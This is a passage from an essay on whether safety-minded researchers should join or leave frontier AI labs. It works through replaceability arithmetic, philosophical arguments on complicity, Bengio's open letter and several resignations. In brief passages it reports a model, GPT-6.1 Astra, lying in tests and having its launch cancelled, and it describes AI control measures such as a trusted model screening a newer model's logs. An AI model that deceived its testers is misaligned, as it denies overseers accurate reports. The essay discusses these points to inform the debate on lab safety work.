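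The capabilities example also assumes that the replacement would do more harm, which is far from obvious. Companies usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best. Koehler (2024) concludes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that someone with an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. Suppose the next candidate is careless but also less able, and so would do 8 units of harm rather than the 12 assumed in the example. Then the careful researcher's impact is −2 even if a replacement is certain, and no value of *r* makes it positive.

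*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises engineers never to work at a frontier lab, lists the idea that a less careful researcher would take the job among the argument's hidden assumptions. An engineer who relies on this assumption must be no better than the replacement at making models more powerful, which means that "humanity's future could depend on my not being too good at my job".

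### Deriving *r* from a simple labour market

People usually guess *r*, but a textbook model of supply and demand gives a way to estimate it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) uses the model to estimate how many extra jobs are created when one more person enters a field.

The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly researchers and labs respond to pay. If a 1% rise in pay attracts 2% more researchers, the elasticity of supply is 2. If the same rise leads labs to employ 1% fewer, the elasticity of demand is 1, ignoring the minus sign.

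Suppose one more researcher joins the market. Pay has to fall a little before the labs will employ everyone who wants to work at the going rate. As it falls, the labs create some extra jobs and some researchers leave for other work. Say that each dollar off the salary creates *d* jobs and drives out *s* researchers. Together these have to make room for exactly one newcomer, so pay falls by 1/(*s* + *d*) dollars. The newcomer therefore drives out *s*/(*s* + *d*) of a researcher, on average, and adds *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a job. Supply and demand start from the same salary and the same number of jobs, so *s* and *d* are in the same proportion as the two elasticities. Hence

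*r* = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

When a researcher leaves, the same thing happens in reverse. Pay rises slightly, *r* of a replacement joins on average, and the number of jobs falls by 1 − *r*.

| Supply elasticity compared with demand elasticity | *r* | Impact in the safety post | Impact in the capabilities post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.33 | +8.0 | −6.0 |
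| Equal | 0.50 | +7.0 | −4.0 |
| Twice as large | 0.67 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| Five times as large | 0.83 | +5.0 | 0 |
| Nine times as large | 0.90 | +4.6 | +0.8 |

The capabilities researcher breaks even only if supply is five times as elastic as demand. Her replacement is a fifth more harmful than she is, and if that gap were smaller, the ratio would have to be even higher. The safety researcher's impact is positive in every row.

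80,000 Hours argues that this applies even to one person. If 1,000 extra workers would change the number of jobs, each has on average a thousandth of that effect. Most applicants change nothing, but a few happen to apply when a company is about to reconsider its salaries.

A better reason for caution is that economists struggle to measure these elasticities even in ordinary occupations. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how strongly the supply of nurses to an individual hospital responds to pay. One found an elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other found 0.1. If the elasticity of demand were 1, *r* would range from 0.09 to 0.79 across those estimates. Nobody has published anything as careful for AI researchers, so an insider who is confident that *r* is 0.9 rather than 0.7 is guessing, and in the capabilities example, whether to take the job depends on that guess.

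### Does a market for scarce specialists work this way?

The model assumes many employers and many workers of roughly equal skill, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they think some researchers are worth vastly more than others.

80,000 Hours thought the model would fail for very specialised jobs. Its examples were the charity evaluator GiveWell and the trading firm Jane Street, which had trouble finding enough people who met their standards. Such an employer hires everyone who qualifies, so if a qualified person says no, the position stays unfilled and *r* is close to zero.

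At the other extreme, an employer may have a fixed number of places, as British medical schools do. If one person refuses a place, somebody else takes it, so *r* is close to 1. A lab could be similar if computing power limited how many researchers it could use, since each needs chips for experiments. This is a good argument for an insider who wants to defend a high *r*, because it doesn't require replacements to be as good as the people who leave.

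In the ordinary model, specialisation makes both supply and demand less elastic. People with rare skills and a strong preference for one kind of work don't leave when pay falls, and employers who depend on those skills can't easily do without them. The net effect on *r* is unclear, but it is hard to get a ratio of five to one this way. 80,000 Hours guessed that *r* is above one half in banking and consultancy, where workers can easily move to other industries, and below it in charities, whose workers are attached to the cause. Safety researchers seem more like charity workers in this respect, while a software engineer who builds a lab's billing system is more like a consultant.

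Pay and hiring also suggest that good researchers are hard to replace. Koehler argued in 2024 that high salaries and fast hiring at frontier labs showed that talent was a substantial bottleneck. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company has little reason to offer that much if it thinks the next candidate is nearly as good. But these offers went to stars, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to replace an average engineer.

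Application numbers seem to suggest the opposite. *Prometheus's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous job-seeker, reports that AI safety organisations usually mention 400 to 700 applicants per job in their rejections. With that many applicants, a post will rarely stay empty. But the second-best of 700 may still be much weaker than the best, so the number of applicants is good evidence about *r* but poor evidence about *w*. The figures also come from safety organisations rather than the labs.

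To estimate this for a single job rather than the whole industry, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. If the hiring manager says the job would go unfilled, that would suggest an *r* near zero, but a manager who is trying to recruit you has an obvious reason to say so.

### Where does the replacement come from?

Someone who leaves a lab can usually name two or three people who would be happy to take over, but those people already have jobs, so hiring one of them opens a vacancy elsewhere. If the replacement comes from Google, Google may hire from a start-up, which then has to find somebody else. The chain ends when somebody enters from outside the field or an employer gives up and leaves a post empty. A leaver who concludes from the available replacements that *r* is close to 1 overlooks these later vacancies.

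When a job does harm whichever lab it is at, the effect of taking it depends on where the displaced candidate ends up. Suppose the careful capabilities researcher takes the post and keeps out a careless rival, who then finds similar work at another lab half the time. She prevents, on average, only 6 of the rival's 12 units of harm, so at an *r* of 0.9 her impact is −10 + 0.9 × 6 = −4.6 rather than +0.8. The labour-market formula accounts for this if the market includes all the labs, because *r* then counts only people who leave the field altogether. Insiders who look at their own team see a much higher *r*.

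In a safety post, the same correction raises the successful candidate's estimated impact, because the candidate who doesn't get the job may do useful safety work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours calls this a ripple effect. If that work is worth 3 units, the estimate rises from 5.2 to 7.6.

Carlsmith faces the same problem with a whole company. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would be at OpenAI or Google, making those companies more careful. Others might be in universities or government.

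By 2026, the replacement might be an AI model. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks, one of the facts that alarmed Nathan Calvin. A lab that can give a departing researcher's work to a model may never advertise the post, and *r* should then measure how much of the work still gets done. Whether Claude would be a less conscientious replacement depends on how well Anthropic has aligned it, which many of the departing researchers were working to find out.

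### "I am easily replaced" and "my presence matters"

Insiders sometimes say both that they would be easy to replace and that they would be hard to replace. Both claims can be true if they concern different qualities. A lab may have plenty of applicants who can train a model but few who would object to releasing it too soon.

A researcher goes wrong when she uses one claim to assess the harm her work does and the other to assess the good. Suppose her work does 4 units of good by making models follow instructions more reliably, and 6 units of harm by making them more useful, which speeds up the race. Her likely replacement, who is somewhat less careful and less able, would do 2 units of good and 5 of harm.

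The same replacement would have done both the good and the harm, so she shouldn't credit herself with +4 by saying that the harm would have happened anyway but the good depends on her. Her work has a net score of −2 and the replacement's has −3, so her impact is −2 + 3*r*, which is +0.7 if *r* is 0.9 and −0.5 if *r* is 0.5. This calculation may still favour taking the job, but by much less than +4.

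80,000 Hours made this kind of mistake in its early days, when it sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It withdrew that view in 2015. It pointed out that if a job appears to do a large amount of harm, your true impact could be half what it appears to be and still be very harmful. It also worried that the argument had put people off jobs at good organisations because they assumed somebody else would do the work just as well.

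Estimating *v* honestly is hard too. Carlsmith starts from the assumption that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. A researcher who thinks a lab does more harm than good should therefore expect to do more harm than good by working there, unless something about the particular job suggests otherwise. He thinks there are sometimes such exceptions, and that some safety researchers at companies worse than Anthropic are right to be there.

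*v* may also change. Koehler reports that some people warned against working at the labs because colleagues might change a newcomer's mind through social influence rather than good arguments. If the careful safety researcher gradually became like her replacement, her 10 units would fall to 6 and her impact would fall from 5.2 to 1.2. A newcomer can also influence her colleagues, which is one reason insiders give for staying.

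### Remmelt Ellen's post and the replies to it

The formula has no separate term for what a researcher's presence does to a lab's reputation. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) thinks this is the main effect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In his view, safety research can't keep up with the growth of the models, but it makes a lab look serious, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. If he is right, *v* is negative even in a safety job.

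A reader commenting on a second copy of the post gave the insiders' answer: "If you don't take that job, someone less qualified will." The reader argued that the replacement would on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety, and that the lab would still get its good publicity, only a little less effectively. The same reader thought that worried people should probably take capabilities jobs too, since someone who wasn't worried would otherwise do the work about as well.

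Another reader had asked why it would be worse for someone from the effective altruism movement to fill these posts than for an outsider. Ellen replied that considering only individual decisions was limiting. He wanted the AI safety community as a whole to stop endorsing the labs, and said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join them.

Derek Shiller asked Ellen whether he wanted the labs to spend less on safety or to fill the same posts with people who were less capable or less worried. Ellen answered that where safety jobs were close to ceremonial, he would prefer the labs not to hire for them and to admit that they were scaling up recklessly, but he added that this wasn't going to happen. This concession is important because if the labs will fill the posts anyway, a researcher who stays away doesn't eliminate them.

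Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the best reply. He first restated the argument in a form that Ellen accepted: a better safety team makes a lab look much safer but makes it only slightly safer. He agreed that the conclusion followed from this premise but doubted the premise. Among other things, he doubted that investors or regulators would notice whether a safety team had any first-rate researchers.

A lot depends on that last doubt. Suppose any respectable-looking safety hire does 7 units of harm by improving the lab's image. The careful researcher then scores 10 − 7 = 3, and her replacement scores 6 − 7 = −1. At an *r* of 0.8 her impact is +3.8, so she should take the job even though Ellen is right about the publicity. Now suppose outsiders can tell the two apart, and the careful researcher is famous, so hiring her does 12 units of harm while hiring her replacement does 5. She scores −2, the replacement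 scores +1, and her impact is −2.8. Ellen's argument therefore applies much more strongly to well-known researchers, whose names a lab can use, than to a new graduate.

Well-known organisations can also lend labs credibility. A reader of the post asked Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours whether its recommendations created a "Halo Effect" for the labs, since people know the organisation for wanting to do good. Hilton had already written that 80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen, and that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers. Unlike most new employees, Carlsmith published a long list of his reservations about Anthropic when he joined it, so that people would not read more endorsement into the move than he intended.

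### When everyone reasons the same way

A single researcher can usually assume that her colleagues will stay. Suppose 100 careful people hold capabilities posts like the one in the first example. The lab could replace any one of them nine times out of ten, so each is right to think that staying slightly reduces the total harm. But suppose the lab could find only 50 replacements, all less careful, if everyone left. Those 50 would do 600 units of harm, while the 100 careful researchers do 1,000, so the group does 400 units more harm by staying even though each member was right to stay given that the others did.

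The arithmetic gives the opposite result for safety posts. If 100 safety researchers stay, they do 1,000 units of good. If they all leave, 50 replacements would do 300, so a mass departure would lose 700 units of good. Someone who wants safety staff to resign together, as Bengio does, has to think that the resignations would do enough good in other ways to outweigh that loss.

A large group of employees is much harder to replace than one, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. More than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned, and within days he was chief executive again. Probably few of them could have achieved this individually. But they had a rich company ready to hire them, and they wanted their chief executive back, which is easier to agree on than a safety standard.

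Some philosophers think that a person whose reasoning closely matches other people's should choose as if choosing for all of them. Carlsmith considers this view when he asks whether Anthropic should drop out of the race. He answers that Anthropic's choice isn't linked to those of some competitors, who intend to charge ahead whatever others do. A researcher's choice to leave likewise isn't linked to that of her careless replacement, but it is linked to those of her careful colleagues, who read the same essays, share her worries and may well be waiting to see what she does. A promise to resign if 200 others do would let them act together without anyone having to go first.

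Ellen noticed another problem with many people making the same argument. Staff at three competing labs can all say that their lab must move quickly because a less cautious one would otherwise get ahead. They can't all be right, since the three labs can't each be more careful than the other two. The argument about individual jobs doesn't have this problem, because every careful researcher in the industry might be replaced by someone less careful.

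### George the chemist and the bean thieves

Suppose a researcher has done the calculation honestly and it favours taking a harmful job. Some philosophers would still tell her not to.

Bernard Williams invented the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the job will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

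By the formula, George should accept, because *r* is 1 and *w* is worse than *v*. Williams thought this was too simple. George has built his life partly on his opposition to these weapons, and a theory that requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that useful leaves him with no commitments of his own. The theory also makes him as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for what he does himself.

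An obvious objection is that the people the weapons might kill have little reason to care about George's integrity. If he would slow the research by taking the job, his refusal puts them in more danger. Williams's case is more persuasive about what taking the job would do to George than about what he owes to everybody else.

Unlike George, many researchers at AI labs hope that AI will turn out well and want to help. Carlsmith's position is closer to George's, because the only justification he accepts for trying to build superintelligence is roughly the one the older chemist gives George. Carlsmith also warns that people can abuse this justification, for example when they mainly want to be part of the excitement.

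Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He too begins with a weapons scientist, who admits that his country would do better not to carry out the research but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

Glover also responds to people who say their own share is too small to matter. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, highlights his story of the baked-bean bandits. A hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager could notice what any one bandit had done, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility treats each bandit as having done a hundredth of the total harm, even though nobody could perceive that share.

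Dividing the risk equally among the people who build a model is a good answer to an employee who says she is one of thousands. Suppose 1,000 people build a model that adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. Each person's share is one chance in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together do harm, although no single act seems to make a difference. His solution is the one 80,000 Hours used for labour markets. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25, most customers have no effect, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each customer is responsible for one chicken.

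Neither answer refutes George's excuse, which is that somebody else would make his contribution, not that it is small. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone harms nobody. To stop the set from including everyone's acts, he limited it to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Careful researchers belong to such a group if the labs couldn't build dangerous models without them, but they may not if careless people could build the models alone. So even Parfit's reply partly depends on how many replacements a lab could find if all its careful researchers left.

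Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) holds that people share responsibility for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part changes the result. On this view, a researcher's responsibility doesn't depend on who would replace them. 80,000 Hours appeals to a similar intuition when it says it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Koehler also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done anyway.

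According to Pomona College's notes, Glover worried that if the older chemist's argument became widely accepted, people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, and he discussed keeping it secret to prevent this. After seeing readers misuse its advice, 80,000 Hours wrote that it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability. The argument is already common knowledge at the AI labs, so it is too late to keep it quiet there.

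On Kutz's view, a safety researcher is not automatically complicit in everything her lab does. A METR evaluator may work in the same building and study the same models without taking part in building them. But a researcher whose methods go straight into the next product does take part, even if she took the job to make the product safer. This is the second half of the dilemma Benton describes, and it remains even if a less careful researcher would take her job.

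## Do safety researchers achieve more by staying or by leaving?

A safety researcher might do more good somewhere else, even if a less careful person would take her job. Yoshua Bengio told lab staff this on 8 October 2026, in an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave.

### What Bengio asks, and what he concedes

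Bengio begins by recalling that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and because he assumed other people would fix any problem in time. ChatGPT changed his mind. He says he isn't judging those who stay at the labs, but he clearly worries that they are reasoning as he once did.

He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had just given speeches much like his own to the UN Security Council, yet their companies were still hurrying towards AI that improves itself. He rejects the claim that America must reach it before China, and each American company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He also doesn't expect enough regulation in time. He sees LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, as somewhere else the researchers could go. It is trying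 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he writes that it now lacks time "and people like you".

So the letter is partly a recruitment pitch, and Bengio doesn't hide that. He also grants that there are "real reasons to continue" and gives most weight to the main argument for staying, which is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

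Two of Bengio's premises also give safety researchers a reason to stay. If governments won't act in time and the companies won't stop, the most powerful AI of the next few years will come from the labs, and its safety will depend a good deal on who works there. Bengio can answer this objection if LawZero's design is ready soon enough and someone with a frontier model adopts it, or if enough resignations would slow the labs down. He is confident about LawZero's progress, but that progress doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt the design.

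Slowing the race is also an odd standard for judging most safety researchers, because they are trying to make the models safer. Carlsmith separates "capability restraint" (holding back the development of AI) from "safety progress" (learning to make it safe). He thinks restraint is extremely important, but that many versions of it only provide more time, which somebody has to use to make safety progress.

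There is no known direct reply to Bengio from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so their position has to be inferred from what insiders have said about the same choice on other occasions.

### What a researcher can do only inside

One new recruit to a lab's safety team, who published the considerations for and against joining before starting, put much weight on being close to the systems the lab deploys. The recruit argued that technical safety work does good only if it changes a system that somebody uses. An outsider has to get a result to someone at the lab, convince them, and see it adopted in a product, while an insider has a manager whose job is to help get it adopted. If very capable AI is only a few years away, outsiders' results may not reach products in time.

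When Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, his letter listed among his achievements there defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*. A university researcher could have invented such a defence but not installed it on Claude. The defences remained when Sharma left, however, so his case doesn't settle whether researchers achieve more by staying.

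Insiders have a smaller advantage in doing research than in putting it to use. The new recruit conceded that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs, which imported them later. Redwood Research pioneered the latest example, AI control, which is a set of methods for getting useful work out of a model that might be hostile. Even if outsiders have many of the ideas, a lab still needs people who can recognise a good one and fit it to its own models. A critic of lab jobs replied that the engineers who build the models could simply follow a good enough manual written by outsiders. Perhaps they could, but nobody has written that manual, and applying an unfinished one takes far more skill.

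Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is hard to do from anywhere else. He went there to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He raises a serious objection to this work, which is that most of the danger probably comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, and better wording won't help with those. He answers that an obedient system could still do terrible harm if its instructions were bad, and that a lot of behaviour falls between obedience and defiance. He also expects the job to teach him whether the ideas about alignment he developed from a distance work in practice at a company.

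One reader said Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The tone somewhat supports that reading, but Carlsmith can believe that nobody should be building superintelligence yet and still want careful people inside the companies trying to build it.

Carlsmith also disagrees that people who want restraint should always work for it from outside. He thinks much of the good a lab is well placed to do would make restraint more likely. Critics can reply that a company has strong reasons to resist restraint. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

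### Ten people at a reckless company

Carlsmith chose a lab that he trusted on safety more than some of its competitors. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagines a much worse employer. The company is rushing to build powerful AI, and only about ten of its employees take the danger of misaligned models seriously. Shlegeris asks what those ten could do.

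They couldn't stop a launch, so they would have to choose measures that take little of the company's time or money and need almost no one's permission. For instance, they might use an older, more trusted model to check a new model's logs and flag anything suspicious, or collect examples of bad behaviour that would alarm their colleagues. Neither would make the company safe, but if it had no monitoring before, even crude monitoring could catch something important.

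On this reasoning, the first few careful people at a lab matter most, especially at the labs that care least about safety. This is a problem for insiders who are concentrated at one lab. In akrolsmir's copy of the July letter on pacing AI development, Anthropic has far more signatories than Meta, so one more worried researcher probably adds less at Anthropic than at Meta. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously and admits that by joining he makes the concentration slightly worse.

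Ellen's objection, that safety staff make a lab look more responsible than it is, is also strongest here. Ten respected researchers might give a reckless company a good reputation it couldn't otherwise get. The researchers could limit this effect by saying plainly in public how little power they have, if the company let them.

80,000 Hours has never given blanket advice to stay or leave. In its 2023 review of lab jobs, it called them among the best ways to gain AI-specific skills, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. By the time it revised the review in May 2024, the past year's events had made it more worried about the companies, but it still thought some people should work there, depending on the role, the company and the person.

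### Does safety work mostly help the labs to scale?

The essay that tells engineers never to join a frontier lab makes no exception for safety roles. It says that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses building larger models without solving the hard parts of alignment. It cites training on human feedback as an example, and adds that even a test for dangerous abilities can become a target for engineers trying to make the next model more capable.

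The history of training on human feedback supports the charge that safety work enables scaling, but the effect of that work depends on what the company would have done without it. A filter against bioweapons speeds up the race if the company would otherwise have held the model back, but only makes the model less dangerous if the company would have released it anyway. The argument for leaving depends on the first case being common, yet a critic who thinks the labs are reckless should expect them to release models with or without the filter.

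The essay tests a lab by whether it can notice that its safety efforts are failing and stop scaling until it understands more. Every major lab fails, according to the essay. OpenAI has since passed part of the test by noticing that GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved and cancelling the launch, but it didn't stop scaling. According to Nolan, it had already begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

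In the discussion beneath the essay, one reader called this attitude to the labs selective fatalism. The reader argued that if a lab has even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, a researcher who raises it to 20.01% has done something extraordinary. Another reader replied that this ignores the harm her work does to everyone else. Suppose outside groups would have an 80% chance of success given enough time. By speeding up the lab, she might leave them less time, and lowering their chance by only 0.0025 percentage points would cancel out her gain of 0.01 points.

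That figure looks like a guess, but it follows from a simple model. Let *a* be the chance that the labs solve the problem, and *b* the chance that outsiders solve it if the labs don't. The overall chance of success is

*a* + (1 − *a*)·*b*.

A gain inside the lab helps only in cases where the outsiders would have failed, so it counts for 1 − *b* of its size. A loss to the outsiders hurts only where the lab fails, so it counts for 1 − *a*. The two cancel when

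loss ÷ gain = (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 20% and *b* at 80%, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter.

| Outsiders' chance if the labs fail | Loss to outsiders that cancels a 0.01-point gain at the lab |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0025 points |
| 50% | 0.0063 points |
| 20% | 0.0100 points |
| 5% | 0.0119 points |

The loss should include whatever she would have contributed as an outsider, since she can't work in both places. Ignoring the effect on the speed of the race, if she would add equally to either side's chance of success, she should join the side more likely to succeed. If access to models and computing power instead makes her three times as effective at the lab, she should stay unless the outsiders' chance is above about 73%.

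Bengio accepts that insiders have better resources, so in this model he can favor leaving only if he has a high estimate of what LawZero and its allies can do, as he apparently does. Many insiders would put *b* near the bottom of the table, partly because a solution found outside helps only if the labs use it. Adding back the harm from speeding up the race strengthens the case for leaving in every row, but nobody knows by how much. That harm may be close to nothing for a researcher who writes safety filters, but it could easily be larger than the gain for one who makes models better at following instructions.

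The essay also gives three reasons to doubt that insiders will be able to sound the alarm. A lab will share its most worrying information only with senior staff. A whistleblower can usually speak out only once, because the company will then move her away from sensitive work. And there may never be one clear moment to speak, so an insider may keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late.

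### What three people left to do

By the autumn of 2026, several insiders had left rather than keep waiting. Their reasons were quite different, and only one closely matches what Bengio is asking for.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, worked on pretraining, not safety. He had done so for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Because his job was to make models more capable, his departure is weak evidence about whether people who write safeguards should leave. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he didn't call it fake.

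Coxon did not tell his colleagues to resign either. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he asked whether lab researchers should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Researchers can call for different conditions while still employed, but Coxon had to leave to speak without a stake in the company. He told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. That made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, and his post drew more than 115 million views.

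Booth (2026) reports in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that Coxon talked to many colleagues before he left and found broad agreement that the industry was on a dangerous path. He thought a kind of fatalism kept them in their jobs. They had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Bengio quotes this passage as a reason to leave, but it also describes the kind of people Shlegeris wants inside a reckless company, who do what they can with the power they have. If Coxon is right, the problem is that these colleagues had stopped trying to change anything beyond their own work.

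Joe Benton is the best example for Bengio's side, because he did safety work at Anthropic and left to do more of it. Benton fears that a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which should make it harder for companies to refuse them. He couldn't have done this at Anthropic, however much freedom it gave him, because an employee's check on his own employer isn't independent.

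Benton gave up some access in exchange, even though METR's staff were working inside Anthropic that autumn. That trade is reasonable for a researcher whose job is to judge the company publicly, but poor for one trying to make its models safer.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he quit around the start of October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reasons, which mostly concern OpenAI rather than work waiting for him elsewhere. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company had thrived by trial and error, that this was no longer good enough, and that it lacked the necessary care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that AI companies "don't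 know how" to do this, "but other people do".

If he is right about that, OpenAI needs to hire some of those people to work inside it. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

### Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and stayed

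Evan Hubinger was Benton's manager at Anthropic. One of them left and the other stayed, but they seem to hold much the same view of the danger, so their disagreement can't be about how serious it is.

When Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reports. Both are senior staff and wrote this shortly before Anthropic's public share sale, which suggests that employees there, at least, don't have to resign to say that AI might kill everyone.

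Their statements are weaker evidence that insiders can blow the whistle. Both men described a general danger that their chief executive also talks about. Neither revealed a secret or accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Coxon did make that accusation, and said that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. An employee who wants to make such accusations may still need to leave first.

The resignation and the endorsements also depended on each other, so the result can't be credited to leaving or staying alone. Researchers had quit labs with dire warnings before, but Nolan thought this case was different because key people still at Anthropic backed Coxon up. Without them, the company could have treated him as one unhappy engineer who didn't work on safety. His supporters, in turn, might not have spoken that week if he hadn't resigned.

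### Organised pressure from staff

While Hubinger and Marks spoke as individuals, other researchers acted together to try to change their companies' decisions. Curi describes several results at OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers also took some credit for OpenAI's new support for state AI bills. One source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, but a White House official disputed this.

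These are bigger concessions than most resignations have won, but staff got them partly because they could leave. Curi explains that the best researchers have enormous leverage over their employers because they are so scarce. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation pays more attention to complaints from people who could leave. He also noticed that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Both effects apply to Bengio's letter. It makes the threat of resignation more believable, which helps everyone who stays, but if only the most worried people resign, the next petition will have fewer signatures. A credible threat that few people carry out might well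 be better than either mass resignation or universal loyalty.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that staff debate was a good thing, but that the company changed its policies ultimately because of what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said that executives were also responding to public hostility and recent safety incidents, and that they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All these pressures pushed in the same direction in the same few months, so it is impossible to say how much the researchers achieved.

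The July letter is weaker evidence of staff putting pressure on their bosses than it looks, because some of those bosses supported it too. Fortune lists Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, among the senior people who signed, and Mowshowitz adds OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

Curi points to the dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent, though OpenAI denies that dissent was the reason. A company can also remove a whole team at once. In February, CNN cited a report that OpenAI had disbanded the "mission alignment" team it had set up in 2024 to promote its founding goal.

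### Influence that nobody sees

All these cases come from people who made news. If a researcher persuades her manager to spend another two weeks testing a model, she usually can't tell anyone outside, and the public sees only that the model came out in March. A resignation letter is meant to be public. The record therefore makes leaving look more effective, relative to staying, than it really is.

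Insiders can't claim too much from this, because quiet failures are as hard to see as quiet successes. A researcher who raises the same concern for three years and loses every time also leaves no public trace. So there is no more evidence for a great deal of hidden influence than for none.

The limited evidence points in both directions. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI's own staff designed and ran, and the company acted on the results. Without safety staff, it might have learned about the model's lying from its customers. However, Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic team leader, recalled how hard it was to win any decision that risked falling behind. He was well placed to see quiet influence but seems to have seen little, though his is only one account and he had already decided to leave.

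Evaluators who work inside the labs could count how often safety staff asked for a delay, a further test or a restriction, and how often they got it, without revealing what the requests concerned. If staff got what they asked for nine times in ten, Bengio's letter would look mistaken about safety teams, but if they got it only one time in ten, more of them ought to take his advice.

Even without data on this question, a researcher can decide in advance what would make her leave. The Anthropic employee who mentioned writing a list of such conditions later said it included a severe or wilful breach of the company's RSP, misleading the public about it, and abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic agreed that Carlsmith could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, and that he would need approval only to write about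 his work there. If he finds that he can't write as he wants to, he will consider that a strong reason to leave.

If a company can change an employee's condition for resigning by amending a document, the employee can't rely on that condition to decide when to leave. Staff and critics disagreed, for example, about whether version 3 of the RSP broke a promise or merely updated it. A better condition would refer to an event that the company can't redefine, such as the release of a model over the written objection of its own safety team.

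## Does harsh criticism damage the credibility of AI safety?

Researchers sometimes denounce a lab when they resign from it. Some colleagues who stay share their fears but wish that they and outside critics would use milder language. People tend to ignore critics who sound hysterical, and may then ignore sober critics as well.

This worry combines four separate claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

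| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed warnings make people less likely to believe later ones | Joe Carlsmith, who wants Anthropic to ration its warnings | Whether people respond less after false alarms |
| Extreme language discredits moderates by association | Dario Amodei | Whether moderate groups lose support when an extreme group appears beside them |
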